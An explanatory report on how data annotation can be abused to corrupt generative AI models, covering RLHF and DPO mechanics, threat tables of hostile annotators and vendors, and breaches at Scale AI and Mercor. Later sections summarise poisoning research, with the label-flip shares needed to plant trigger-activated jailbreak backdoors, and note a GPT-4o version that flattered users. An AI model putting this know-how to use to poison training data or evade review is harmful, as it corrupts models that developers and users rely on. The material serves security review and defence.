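# Security risks from data annotation in generative AI: hostile and careless annotators, biased labels and unsafe labelling tools

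## How annotators' work becomes a model's behaviour

Data annotation is the work of adding human judgements to data so that a machine-learning model can train on it. For generative AI models, which produce text, images or code, annotators write sample answers, compare and grade the model's answers, and mark content as safe or unsafe. They do this after the model has learnt to predict text from a very large amount of internet material, and their labels determine much of how it responds to users, including which requests it helps with or declines and what tone it takes. Anyone who can change the labels can therefore change the model's behaviour, whether they are an annotator or an intruder in the labelling platform, the software where annotators see data and enter labels. Careless or prejudiced annotators can do similar damage unintentionally.

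### Demonstrations, preference labels and safety annotations

A Chinese draft standard, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), contains compact examples of the kinds of annotation that matter most here. (SAMR is China's market regulator and SAC its standards administration; a final version followed in April 2025.)

In a demonstration, an annotator writes or edits an answer for the model to imitate. In the draft's example, someone about to visit Beijing asks about the city, and the annotator's response describes its history, landmarks and opera in several paragraphs.

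A preference label records which of two or more answers an annotator judged better. For the same Beijing prompt, the draft uses the long response as the positive example and pairs it with a brief reply that calls the city vibrant and worth a visit.

Safety annotations teach a model what to refuse or how to answer safely. In the draft's example, the prompt asks how to run a red light safely, and the approved response explains that this is illegal and dangerous and that the driver should stop. Safety annotations can be demonstrations or preference labels. The draft also uses the red-light prompt in a preference pair, where the negative example advises the driver to avoid the cameras. What counts as safe depends on who orders the work. The draft's English translators note that its definition also covers censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

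### What people still label in 2026

The best-known public account of this work is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to write answers and rank model outputs, then used the results to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Models have since taken over much of this work. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training (the stages that follow the first training on internet text), Lambert judges that model-written demonstrations have largely displaced human ones. Models also write prompts, filter answers and check them. For preference labels, he finds that academic studies report comparable results from AI labels, while the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive asset. Automation is attractive because,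 by his estimates, a human preference costs $1 to more than $10 per prompt and an AI one costs under one cent. In Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, people write a set of principles and a model picks whichever of two answers fits them better. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown.

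The work still done by humans now requires more expertise. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on doctors' and lawyers' pay for AI training, experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes contractors who write complex prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its output. They also write rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt.

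Rubrics matter for the security of an annotation operation. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator's request for exhibits, with a rubric that requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and clear, engaging prose. During training, a judge model checks each attempted answer against the rubric, and the training algorithm moves the main model towards the attempts that score best. Because the judge applies each criterion to every attempt at the prompt, an error in one criterion can do more harm than an error in one comparison, whether a person or a model wrote the criterion.

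### How a demonstration enters training

Training on demonstrations is imitation. The software feeds the model the prompt and the annotator's answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and adjusts the model's parameters so that each next token becomes more probable. The quantity it drives down, the loss, is

loss = −Σ log π(next token | prompt, earlier tokens)

where π is the probability that the model assigns. Nothing in this formula separates a true sentence from a false one. If an annotator writes a wrong dose or an insecure line of code, training raises its probability just as it would for a correct line. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations, and went over them sixteen times.

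### How a preference label enters training

Ranking gives an annotator less direct power, because the annotator usually chooses among answers that a model has already produced and adds no text. The choice acts through a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

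P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 2.20 gives 0.9.

The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to produce these scores. For each labelled pair, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

which shrinks as the preferred answer's score climbs above the other's. The reward model has no access to the annotator's reasons. It has the prompt, the answers and the direction of the choice.

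The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The main model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty, with strength β, keeps the main model close to its starting version, because the reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those it trained on. In the InstructGPT project, this stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored the answers in place of the annotators, so any error it had learnt from them affected the main model's training.

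Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the main model's own probabilities can play the part of the reward, measured against a frozen reference copy, π_ref. With A as the preferred answer, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B) / π_ref(B)] )

Each update makes A more likely and B less likely, relative to the reference, and the update is larger the more confidently the model ranks B above A. DPO removes one component from the pipeline, but the labels remain just as influential and now act directly on the main model.

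### Ten votes on one pair

If ten annotators judge one pair and nine prefer A, the best-fitting gap r_A − r_B satisfies σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.9, so it equals the log odds, ln(9/1) ≈ 2.20. Some of the nine could instead flip their labels. Label flipping is a form of poisoning, which means deliberately putting false or harmful items in training data. It leaves the prompt and the answers unchanged.

| Flipped votes | Votes for A and B | Fitted reward gap | Change in the odds of A over B after RLHF, with β = 0.5 |
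|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 and 1 | 2.20 | × 81 |
| 3 | 6 and 4 | 0.41 | × 2.25 |
| 4 | 5 and 5 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 4 and 6 | −0.41 | × 0.44 |

The last column follows from a result that Rafailov and colleagues use in their derivation. At the ideal end point of RLHF, the odds of A over B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). Real training only approximates that point. Three flips leave A in the majority, so a check that looks only at the winning answer would find nothing wrong, but the factor multiplying A's odds has dropped from 81 to little more than 2. Five flips bring the factor below 1, so training favours B.

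A dissenting vote also pulls harder on the gap than a conforming one. At a gap of 2.20, each of the nine votes for A pulls with weight 0.1 and the one vote for B pulls with weight 0.9, so the two sides balance.

### Why a false label reaches beyond its own pair

The example uses ten votes per pair for simplicity, but most real pairs get one vote or a few. Each judgement costs several dollars, so a developer has good reason to spend the money on new prompts rather than more votes on the same pair. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes combining votes as a step that applies only if more than one annotator ranked an output.

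The arithmetic above breaks down when a pair has only one vote. The odds are then one to zero, and the formula alone would widen the score gap without limit. In practice, training stops, and the same parameters produce the scores for all pairs, so what the network learns from one label depends on thousands of others and also affects how it scores their pairs. False labels act mainly through this generalisation. If several of them favour answers that share a feature, such as confident medical advice without a source, the reward model can learn to score the feature itself, and will then reward it on prompts that no annotator has seen.

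Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models trained on some annotators' labels predict the choices of others. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the annotators whose labels they had trained on. This generalisation is useful when the labels are sound, but it also lets a model apply a bad pattern beyond the labels it learned it from.

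Concentrated errors can therefore reverse a preference that random errors would only weaken. If one label in ten flips at random, a true preference of 90% shows up as 82%, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to about 1.52. The order stays the same at any random error rate below one half. But in a hypothetical set of 100,000 labels, of which 1,500 concern one dangerous subject, someone who flips 1,000 of those 1,500 corrupts only 1% of the whole set and reverses the majority on that subject. Experiments are needed to find how few flips would be enough against a real model.

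In the InstructGPT project, annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the software split each ranking into pairs, producing 6 comparisons from four answers and 36 from nine. One reversed ranking could therefore add 36 false comparisons to the data. The annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a false label would be hard to distinguish from honest disagreement.

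### Who handles a label on its way to the model

The requester is the organisation that orders annotation, usually the model developer. It often buys from a vendor, a company that recruits annotators and delivers their work, so it relies on a workforce that another company chose. According to Lambert, the two sides usually agree on long, detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, of which the earliest are the most likely to be discarded. He also reports that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver the agreed data until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

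The annotators know even less about the requester. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows a worker at Mercor, a large vendor, under the pseudonym Katya. She signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software, then joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and criteria. Her managers called the customer only "the client" and did not tell her what the project was for. Other workers later reviewed the data.

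SAMR and SAC name the people who come after the annotator. A reviewer checks the work and returns what falls short, an arbitrator decides disputed items, and a supervisor makes spot checks; the draft bars anyone from holding two of these roles on the same task. Arrangements vary, but access along the chain tends to look like this:

| Role | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Instructions, delivered labels, the trained model's behaviour | The instructions, which batches enter training, any label after delivery |
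| Vendor | Workers' identities, work in progress | Who gets which task, day-to-day guidance, labels before delivery |
| Platform administrator | Stored tasks, labels and activity logs | Permissions, what annotators see on screen, stored labels |
| Annotator | Assigned tasks and guidelines | Their own answers, rankings and grades |
| Reviewer or arbitrator | Submitted or disputed work from many annotators | Whether a label stands, and sometimes its content |

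An annotator can affect only their own tasks, which would be about one fortieth of the total if a team like OpenAI's in 2022 shared the work evenly. A reviewer can affect the output of many annotators. A platform administrator, or an attacker with the administrator's password, may be able to alter all of the annotators' work after the last human check.

### Poisoned labels and poisoned web pages

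Attackers can also try to poison the internet text on which a model first trains. Anyone can publish a web page, whereas changing a label requires a job as an annotator, a stolen account or a break-in to the labelling system. But the developer may not collect the planted page or may filter it out, and any page that remains is mixed with an enormous amount of other text. A false label enters a much smaller dataset, which for the InstructGPT reward model had about 33,000 prompts.

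Annotations also give the model a different signal from web text. From a web page, the model learns to predict what comes next on similar pages, good or bad. An annotation marks an answer as one to give or one to avoid, and developers train on it late, when they are shaping the behaviour users will meet. Labels can also be easier to trace than most scraped text, because they can carry a record of who entered them and when. An investigator who finds one bad label can use that record to find the rest of that person's work.

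Feedback from the public falls between the two. Lambert notes that chat applications now ask ordinary users to choose between answers or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and that some developers may train on the results while others use them only for evaluation. When developers train on this feedback, anyone with a user account can contribute labels without first being interviewed by a vendor.

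## Who can damage the labels, and what has happened so far

A security reviewer has to plan for people who overstep the roles described above or do their jobs badly, and for outsiders who take over someone else's role. Reviewers usually start with a threat table, which lists who might damage the labels, why, and what they could change.

### Five levels of access

Annotators who only compare answers have the narrowest access, since they can change only the label. They can reverse a choice or make it at random, but only on the tasks the platform assigns to them.

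On some projects, annotators write the prompts and then compare the answers. This lets a hostile annotator choose a sensitive subject instead of waiting for one to be assigned. They can also put a particular phrase in some prompts and prefer the worse answers to those prompts. Doing this often enough could create a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

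An annotator who writes or edits answers can introduce a false claim or an insecure piece of code that no model had produced.

Platform administrators often have access to the whole record, including the prompt, the answers, the label, and who entered them and when, for other people's tasks as well as their own. They can change labels after the last review and leave an innocent annotator's name on the result.

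The last level is access to the annotation guidelines and rubrics. Someone who changes a rule does not have to change any labels, because honest annotators will apply the new rule. Suppose someone deletes the requirement to mention drug interactions from a guideline for medical questions. Annotators who follow the altered guideline will still agree with one another, so checking for disagreement will not reveal the change. Gold items, which are tasks with a known correct label mixed into normal work to test annotators, might reveal it if they were written before the change, because careful annotators would suddenly start failing them. Gold items written afterwards would contain the same error.

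### The threat table

| Actor | Likely motive | Usual access | Typical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile annotator | Grievance, ideology, payment from a third party | Label only, prompt and label, or written answer, depending on the task | False labels on a chosen subject, normal work elsewhere |
| Group of colluding accounts | Usually extra pay, sometimes to outvote honest annotators | The same, multiplied by the number of accounts | Matching false labels, which make agreement look high |
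| Careless or overworked annotator | No wish to do harm; saves time under pressure of pay or deadlines | Label only, prompt and label, or written answer | Scattered errors, or a habit such as always picking the longer answer |
| Annotator with a settled bias | No wish to do harm; the labels express a sincere view | Label only, prompt and label, or written answer | Consistent errors on the subjects that the bias touches |
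| Person using another's account | Paid work that they could not get in their own name | Whatever the account holder has | Unpredictable, because nobody has vetted the person doing the work |
| Vendor insider | Meeting a delivery target, hiding poor work, grievance, a bribe | Whole record, often the annotation rules | Changes to many annotators' work at once |
| Outside intruder | Extortion, theft of trade secrets, sabotage | Whatever the stolen credentials allow, up to the whole record and the rules | Often copying only; any changes could be in bulk |

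The same person can appear in more than one row. A careless worker may be using a rented account, and a vendor's project manager may have strong political views. Users who rate a chatbot's answers also belong in the table if the developer trains on their ratings, since they have access to both the prompt and the label and can easily open several accounts.

Some of the motives have evidence behind them. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that contractors at the vendor Mercor said in November 2025 that the company had dismissed them, then offered them a different project at a much lower hourly rate. Mercor had also faced three class actions in seven months over its use of independent contractors. Grievances like these are common in insecure work and seldom lead to sabotage. They justify keeping the hostile annotator in the table, but a reviewer can't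 use them to estimate how likely one is.

Vendors hide the customer's name from annotators, as they did with Katya, the Mercor worker in the previous section. This gives some protection against sabotage, because someone with a grudge against one developer would not know which project to damage. It does not protect against an annotator who wants to influence answers about a subject, such as a war or a vaccine, whichever developer owns the model.

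How many annotators would have to collude depends heavily on how the vendor assigns the work. Take the earlier hypothetical set of 100,000 labels, of which 1,500 concern one dangerous subject, and assume 40 annotators and one vote per pair. If the platform assigns tasks at random, each annotator sees about 37 of the 1,500, and 21 annotators would have to collude to falsify more than half. If the vendor instead sends the subject to five specialists, each sees 300, and three could falsify more than half, as could one person who controls three of the five accounts. Such small teams become more common as annotation moves towards doctors, lawyers and other experts. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many people label each sensitive subject.

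Careless annotators are probably the most numerous actors in the table. Their habits are more concerning than their random mistakes. If many of them save time by choosing the longer answer, the reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores.

### Household images on social media

Most of the publicly known incidents are data leaks, and in one early case annotators leaked the data. In December 2022 Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that workers in Venezuela had posted pictures from inside people's homes, including one of a woman on the toilet, to private social media groups two years earlier. Test versions of iRobot's Roomba robot vacuum cleaner had taken the pictures, and iRobot had sent them to the vendor Scale AI so that workers could label the objects in each room.

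iRobot confirmed that the images came from its machines. It said that these were development models, that the people who had them at home had agreed in writing to send data back, and that it was ending its relationship with the service provider responsible for the leak. Guo found the images in groups where annotators talked about their work, which suggests shop talk more than any plan to harm iRobot.

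The labels were for a robot's vision system, and nobody reported that the workers had falsified any. The case is still relevant to the threat table because it confirms that annotators on a confidential project broke its rules and neither company stopped them. An operation that relies on a signed agreement to keep images private probably relies on something similar to stop annotators from falsifying labels.

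### Scale AI's open documents and disputed work

Business Insider reported in June 2025 that dozens of Scale AI's Google Docs were open to the public, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025). The documents held confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI, as well as private email addresses. Meta had invested about $14 billion in Scale AI weeks earlier. Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from its systems.

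Anyone with the link could edit some of the files as well as read them. If one of those files held the current instructions for a project, they could have changed the annotation rules, which is the most far-reaching kind of access apart from control of the whole record. This doesn't show that anyone did so, but Google Docs keeps a history of edits, so Scale would have been able to check.

In the same month, *Inc.* magazine reported on internal documents about Scale's work for Google in 2023 and 2024. The documents described contributors who submitted what staff called spam, including gibberish, wrong answers and text pasted from ChatGPT. Scale disputed the article and said it had safeguards to find and remove spam before delivery. Both accounts could be accurate, because the documents are evidence that contributors submitted a lot of bad work, and the dispute is about how much of it reached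 Google. Settling that would require comparing the submitted work with the delivered batches, which outsiders don't have.

Business Insider also found spreadsheets in which Scale listed workers by name as good performers or suspected cheats. In both reports, the motive for cheating appears to be money. Workers who want money for little effort may produce thousands of false labels without caring what the model learns, so a reviewer who looks only for people trying to harm the developer will miss these workers.

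### The Mercor breach

The largest case so far, at Mercor, began with a breach two suppliers away. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call models from many developers in the same way. Its maintainers scanned their code with a security tool called Trivy. According to SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, attackers compromised Trivy and reached LiteLLM about a week later, on 27 March 2026. A group called TeamPCP used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions on PyPI, the public site programmers use to install Python packages. The versions were available for roughly 40 minutes, long enough to affect other companies because so much software depends on the package.

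Mercor confirmed on 31 March that it was one of them. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks online attacks, called it the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the TeamPCP campaign had harmed it. Mercor told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside forensic experts were helping to investigate. Fortune (2026) wrote that the breach might have exposed sensitive company and user data, and treated reports about customers' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed.

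The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed much more. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, the group claimed 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents, a little over 4 TB in total. The Record reported the claim as hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor had not validated the larger figure when TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reviewed the evidence, and extortionists have reason to exaggerate. Lapsus$ probably did hold some genuine data. Futurism reports that the news site TechCrunch examined a sample, which referred to data from the messaging service Slack and included videos that appeared to show Mercor's AI systems in conversation with contractors.

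Accounts of the break-in differ too. SANS Internet Storm Center relays a report that the intruders first got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service for private network connections. This report and Mercor's statement about LiteLLM could both be true if, for example, the malicious package had collected the credential. Summaries of the case often leave out these uncertainties. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, presents the exposure of customer data and training information as fact.

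Mercor's customers reacted within days. TechRepublic, citing *WIRED*, reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its training data had leaked. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also investigating. The developers worried most about their training methods. A vendor's files can show what each customer asks annotators to do, and Mercor worked for several competing developers, so a single theft could reveal all their methods.

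Contractors sued Mercor over the breach, and HR Dive, a personnel news site, found at least four class actions in the federal court for northern California in April, several of them filed on the 1st. By 23 April there were at least seven, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The plaintiffs alleged that the breach had exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor said that it strongly disputed the claims. Bloomberg Law describes another suit that also names LiteLLM and a second Mercor supplier, Delve AI, and relies on an Illinois law about using AI to analyse video interviews.

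Mercor eventually published its findings. According to teiss, another security news site, Mercor said the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. The Next Web had earlier reported a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people. The two figures are compatible, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. Mercor also said the breach had a limited effect on customer data because many customers run their own labelling platforms. This is the company's account of its own breach, but the reasoning is sound, since an intruder in a vendor's systems cannot take or change records stored elsewhere.

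Meta ended its work with Mercor after a security review, but the loss did no lasting damage to Mercor's standing with investors. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July, when Mercor was seeking to double its valuation to $20 billion. Mercor announced on 10 November that it had raised $750 million at that valuation, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). A requester should not assume that fear of losing business is enough to make a vendor secure.

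### Staff activity records at Meta

A developer can expose its own training data even when no vendor is involved. In April 2026 Meta began recording keystrokes, mouse movements, clicks and occasional screenshots on the laptops of its US employees, and fed the recordings into its AI models. IBTimes UK's *Meta CTO Says He'd Like to Sue Leakers* (2026) reports that staff could not opt out on company devices and that more than 1,600 signed a petition against the programme. Meta paused the programme on 22 June, after an internal review found that staff could access the collected data across roughly 45,000 database tables.

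These employees were in effect supplying demonstrations, though they had never agreed to be annotators. Many objected, and anyone could have deliberately spoiled the recordings by working oddly. There is no report that anyone did. IBTimes UK describes the tables as accessible, which means that staff could read them, but does not say whether they could also alter them. If they could, the case is a threat to the model itself; if not, it belongs in the same category as the Mercor breach.

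### From stolen data to altered labels

Security specialists distinguish between confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can read data, and integrity, which means that only authorised people can change it. In the household images case and at Mercor and Meta, the confirmed harm was to confidentiality. *Inc.*'s report on Scale is about integrity, and Scale's editable files put both confidentiality and integrity at risk.

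Stolen information can still help someone change labels later. Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), an announcement from a law firm looking for clients, lists data that the Mercor breach may have exposed, including source code, Slack data, internal tickets, and API keys and other secrets, which programs use in place of passwords. The firm has a reason to make the list long, and Mercor has not confirmed all of it. Together with the other cases, though, the list gives a reasonable picture of what a vendor could lose.

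| Exposed item | How it could lead to altered labels | What could still prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator's login | The intruder submits labels in that person's name | A second login check; the small share of tasks that one account receives |
| API keys and other secrets | The intruder changes stored labels in bulk, if the key allows writing | Read-only keys; prompt replacement of exposed ones |
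| Source code | The intruder learns how the platform stores and checks labels | The need for a separate way in |
| Rubrics and gold items | A hostile annotator learns which tasks are tests and answers only those honestly | New gold items after the leak |
| Interview videos and identity documents | An impostor passes as a vetted expert | A live identity check |
| Staff messages and tickets | The intruder imitates a manager and asks for access or a change of rules | Confirmation through a second channel |
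| Editable instructions | Anyone with the link changes the rules | A history of edits that somebody reads |

API keys with write permission are the most direct route, because they can give an attacker access to the whole record without any help from annotators. Stolen rubrics and gold items cause harm more slowly, but the harm is harder to undo. A company can replace a key in minutes, but experts need time to write new test questions, and until those are ready the old ones will make a careful saboteur look like a reliable annotator. Leaked project files can also reveal which customer is behind a code name, which helps someone with a grudge against one developer find the right project.

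After a breach at a vendor, a requester needs to know which files were taken, whether any exposed credential could write to stored labels, when the vendor replaced it, and which batches arrived between the breach and the replacement. At Mercor, four days passed between the release of the malicious package and the public confirmation of the breach. A requester with a copy of the labels from before the break-in could compare the two sets to find altered labels, which otherwise look like any others.

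### Has an annotator sabotaged a model on purpose?

None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of an annotator deliberately poisoning a generative model in public use. Insiders have sabotaged training by other means. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training, and that its commercial models were unaffected. The intern had access to the training work itself, and ByteDance did not mention labels.

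Sabotage through labels could easily escape notice, partly because it may barely change an annotator's overall agreement with colleagues. If annotators agree about 73% of the time, as they did on the InstructGPT project, and one of them reverses every label on a subject that makes up 1.5% of their tasks but labels the rest honestly, that annotator's overall agreement falls to 72.3%. To tell the two figures apart with reasonable confidence, a reviewer would need more than 16,000 tasks labelled by both this annotator and a colleague, but in a team of 40 that shares 100,000 labels, each person does only 2,500. On the chosen subject alone, agreement would drop to 27%, which would stand out even in the annotator's 37 or so labels. To notice this, the reviewer would have to check that subject separately and have second opinions on the same tasks.

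Damage from bad labels may also go unnoticed in the finished model. If the bad behaviour depends on a rare subject or a trigger phrase, ordinary tests will probably miss it. If it does appear, people will look for innocent explanations first. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and partly blamed its use of user feedback, with no suggestion of an attack. An investigator who suspected sabotage would have to trace the behaviour back to particular labels, which would require help from both the vendor, who knows who the workers are, and the requester, who has the model. Even tracing a false label to a named annotator would not prove intent, because the annotator may have just been tired.

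Companies also have little reason to publicise label sabotage. A company that finds a suspicious batch of labels can quietly discard it and retrain. Laws on data breaches often require a company to notify people whose personal information has leaked, and those people can sue, as Mercor's contractors did. False labels rarely create an identifiable victim or a similar duty to notify. The public record would therefore contain more leaks than sabotage even if the two were equally common.

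There are also reasons to think deliberate sabotage is rare. A saboteur risks their income, usually does not know whose model they are training, and may never learn whether the false labels had any effect. Someone who wants to embarrass a developer can leak a document instead and see the result in the news the next day. These reasons apply mainly to a lone annotator with a grievance, and much less to a patient, well-funded group that wants to influence a model on one subject. The public cases are not enough to estimate how often either kind of sabotage occurs, so a reviewer has to rank hostile annotators by what their access would let them do.

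## How much harm a hostile annotator can do with preference labels

The best evidence of what a determined saboteur could achieve comes from researchers who poisoned training data on purpose, since the public incidents can't show this. These researchers usually take a public set of preference labels, falsify a known share of it, train an open model on the result and measure how its behaviour changes. The results depend equally on how many labels the attacker falsifies and on what else the attacker can see or change.

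### A backdoor for any harmful request

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a hostile annotator. They used preference data from Anthropic, in which the same person wrote each prompt and compared two answers to it. The hostile annotator writes harmful requests, adds a trigger to each, and marks the more harmful answer as better. The goal is a universal jailbreak, in which the trigger makes the trained model comply with any harmful request, even on subjects the annotator never wrote about.

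They poisoned the part of the data that concerns harmlessness, about 42,500 comparisons, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their test of the reward model was how often it gave the safer of two answers the higher score. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Share of data poisoned | Safer answer scores higher, no trigger | Safer answer scores higher, trigger present |
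|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With the trigger present, 212 false labels were enough to make the reward model favour the harmful answer more often than the safe one. Tests without the trigger would not have revealed the problem at any level of poisoning.

The final model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF, and tested it on 224 prompts. The backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned 5% of the data, or about 2,100 labels, ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model. The threshold was the same for the 7 and 13 billion parameter models.

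One reason for the gap is that the reward model, not the attacker, scores the answers during reinforcement learning. For the backdoor to work, the main model has to be given prompts containing the trigger, produce harmful answers and receive high scores for them many times. Extra poisoned labels help the attacker in two ways, by making the reward model score harmful answers higher and by putting the trigger into more of the prompts used at this stage. The second effect occurs only if the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning, as Rando and Tramèr assumed. If the developer used separate prompts, the trigger would probably never appear in them.

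The 5% threshold also depends on the set-up. When Rando and Tramèr ran the reinforcement-learning stage twice over the prompts, 3% was enough, although the backdoor was weaker. Poisoning 3% was also enough when all the poisoned items concerned one harmful subject, but the backdoor worked well only on that subject. Nobody checked the labels in any of these runs. A filter for harmful prompts would not have helped, since honest annotators on such a project write harmful prompts too.

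### Label flips alone

An annotator who only compares answers cannot add a trigger. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies this narrower access with an attack called RankPoison, which selects labels to flip so that the model learns to write longer answers, which cost the developer more to produce. The attack made answers longer without weakening the model's safety training. In a variant, answers grew longer only when the question contained a trigger word.

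Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, later ran RankPoison against DPO, flipping 5% of the labels in two public datasets of about 74,000 and 161,000 comparisons. The average answer became longer, as intended, in all six combinations of three models and two datasets, by between 25% and 163%. The largest increase, on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, has a standard error of 55 percentage points, so its true size is very uncertain.

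Length is an easy target because it varies across most pairs and has little to do with what the model learns from the honest labels. Making a model generally harmful by flipping labels is far harder. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried this without a trigger. They had to flip about 25% of the labels, chosen for their influence on training, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random, and they regard 25% as impractical for a real attacker. A trigger makes the task easier, probably because honest annotators never use it, so no honest label contradicts the false ones.

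The attack in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) requires a high level of access. Kusaka and colleagues class it with attacks that add or replace whole comparisons, including the answers. An annotator who only compares answers can't do this, but a vendor insider or an intruder with write access to the stored records could.

### How 0.5% can be enough against DPO

The lowest figure in this literature also comes from Pathmanathan and colleagues. They used the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr and the same kind of backdoor, with a trigger in the prompt and a flipped label, but trained with DPO. They tested three models of about 7 billion parameters and asked GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 7B scored as follows:

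| Share of data poisoned | Comparisons picked at random | Comparisons picked for their influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

About 212 well-chosen labels did as much harm as about 1,700 random ones. The researchers chose them by training a model on the clean data and using it to find the comparisons that affected training most. An attacker would need the honest labels and a good idea of the developer's model to do the same. A similar model is a poor substitute, because the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 7B barely overlapped with those for the other two models.

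A rating of 3.42 is a little above the middle of the scale, so "enough" is a matter of judgement. The researchers scored Mistral 7B with a clean reward model instead of GPT-4, and the harm at 0.5% was about a third of the harm at 1%. More passes through the data increased the harm, as did lowering β, the setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting version.

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that an attacker must poison 0.5% of the preference data to compromise DPO, against at least 4% for PPO. They did not run PPO themselves but took the figure from Rando and Tramèr, whose own estimate is about 5%. The DPO figure is also for labels the attacker selected, while the PPO figure is for labels chosen at random. With random labels, DPO needed 4–5%, much the same as PPO. Careful selection helps an attacker a great deal against DPO, whereas Rando and Tramèr gained almost nothing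 by poisoning only the most harmful conversations when they attacked the reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of PPO-based training make this kind of selection less effective. DPO therefore looks more exposed than PPO to an informed insider, but not clearly more exposed to an ordinary annotator.

A backdoor's trigger can also vary from prompt to prompt, which makes it harder to find by searching for repeated text. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues installed backdoors of this kind in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters by poisoning 3% of the data.

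### Twenty-two models and eight scenarios

Most of these experiments cover two or three models, so they can't show whether some models resist better than others. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mainly using DPO. Their eight scenarios fall into two groups that require different access.

In four scenarios, the attacker wants the model to mention a particular company or political topic whenever a trigger appears. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of Anthropic's preference data, a share they took from *Best-of-Venom*, and had a model rewrite the preferred answers to include the name. An attacker would have to be able to edit answers to do this. In the other four scenarios, the attacker adds a trigger to the prompt and swaps the preferred and rejected answers to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest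 or obedient to instructions. For these, they poisoned 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset. An annotator who writes prompts and compares answers could carry out this second kind of attack.

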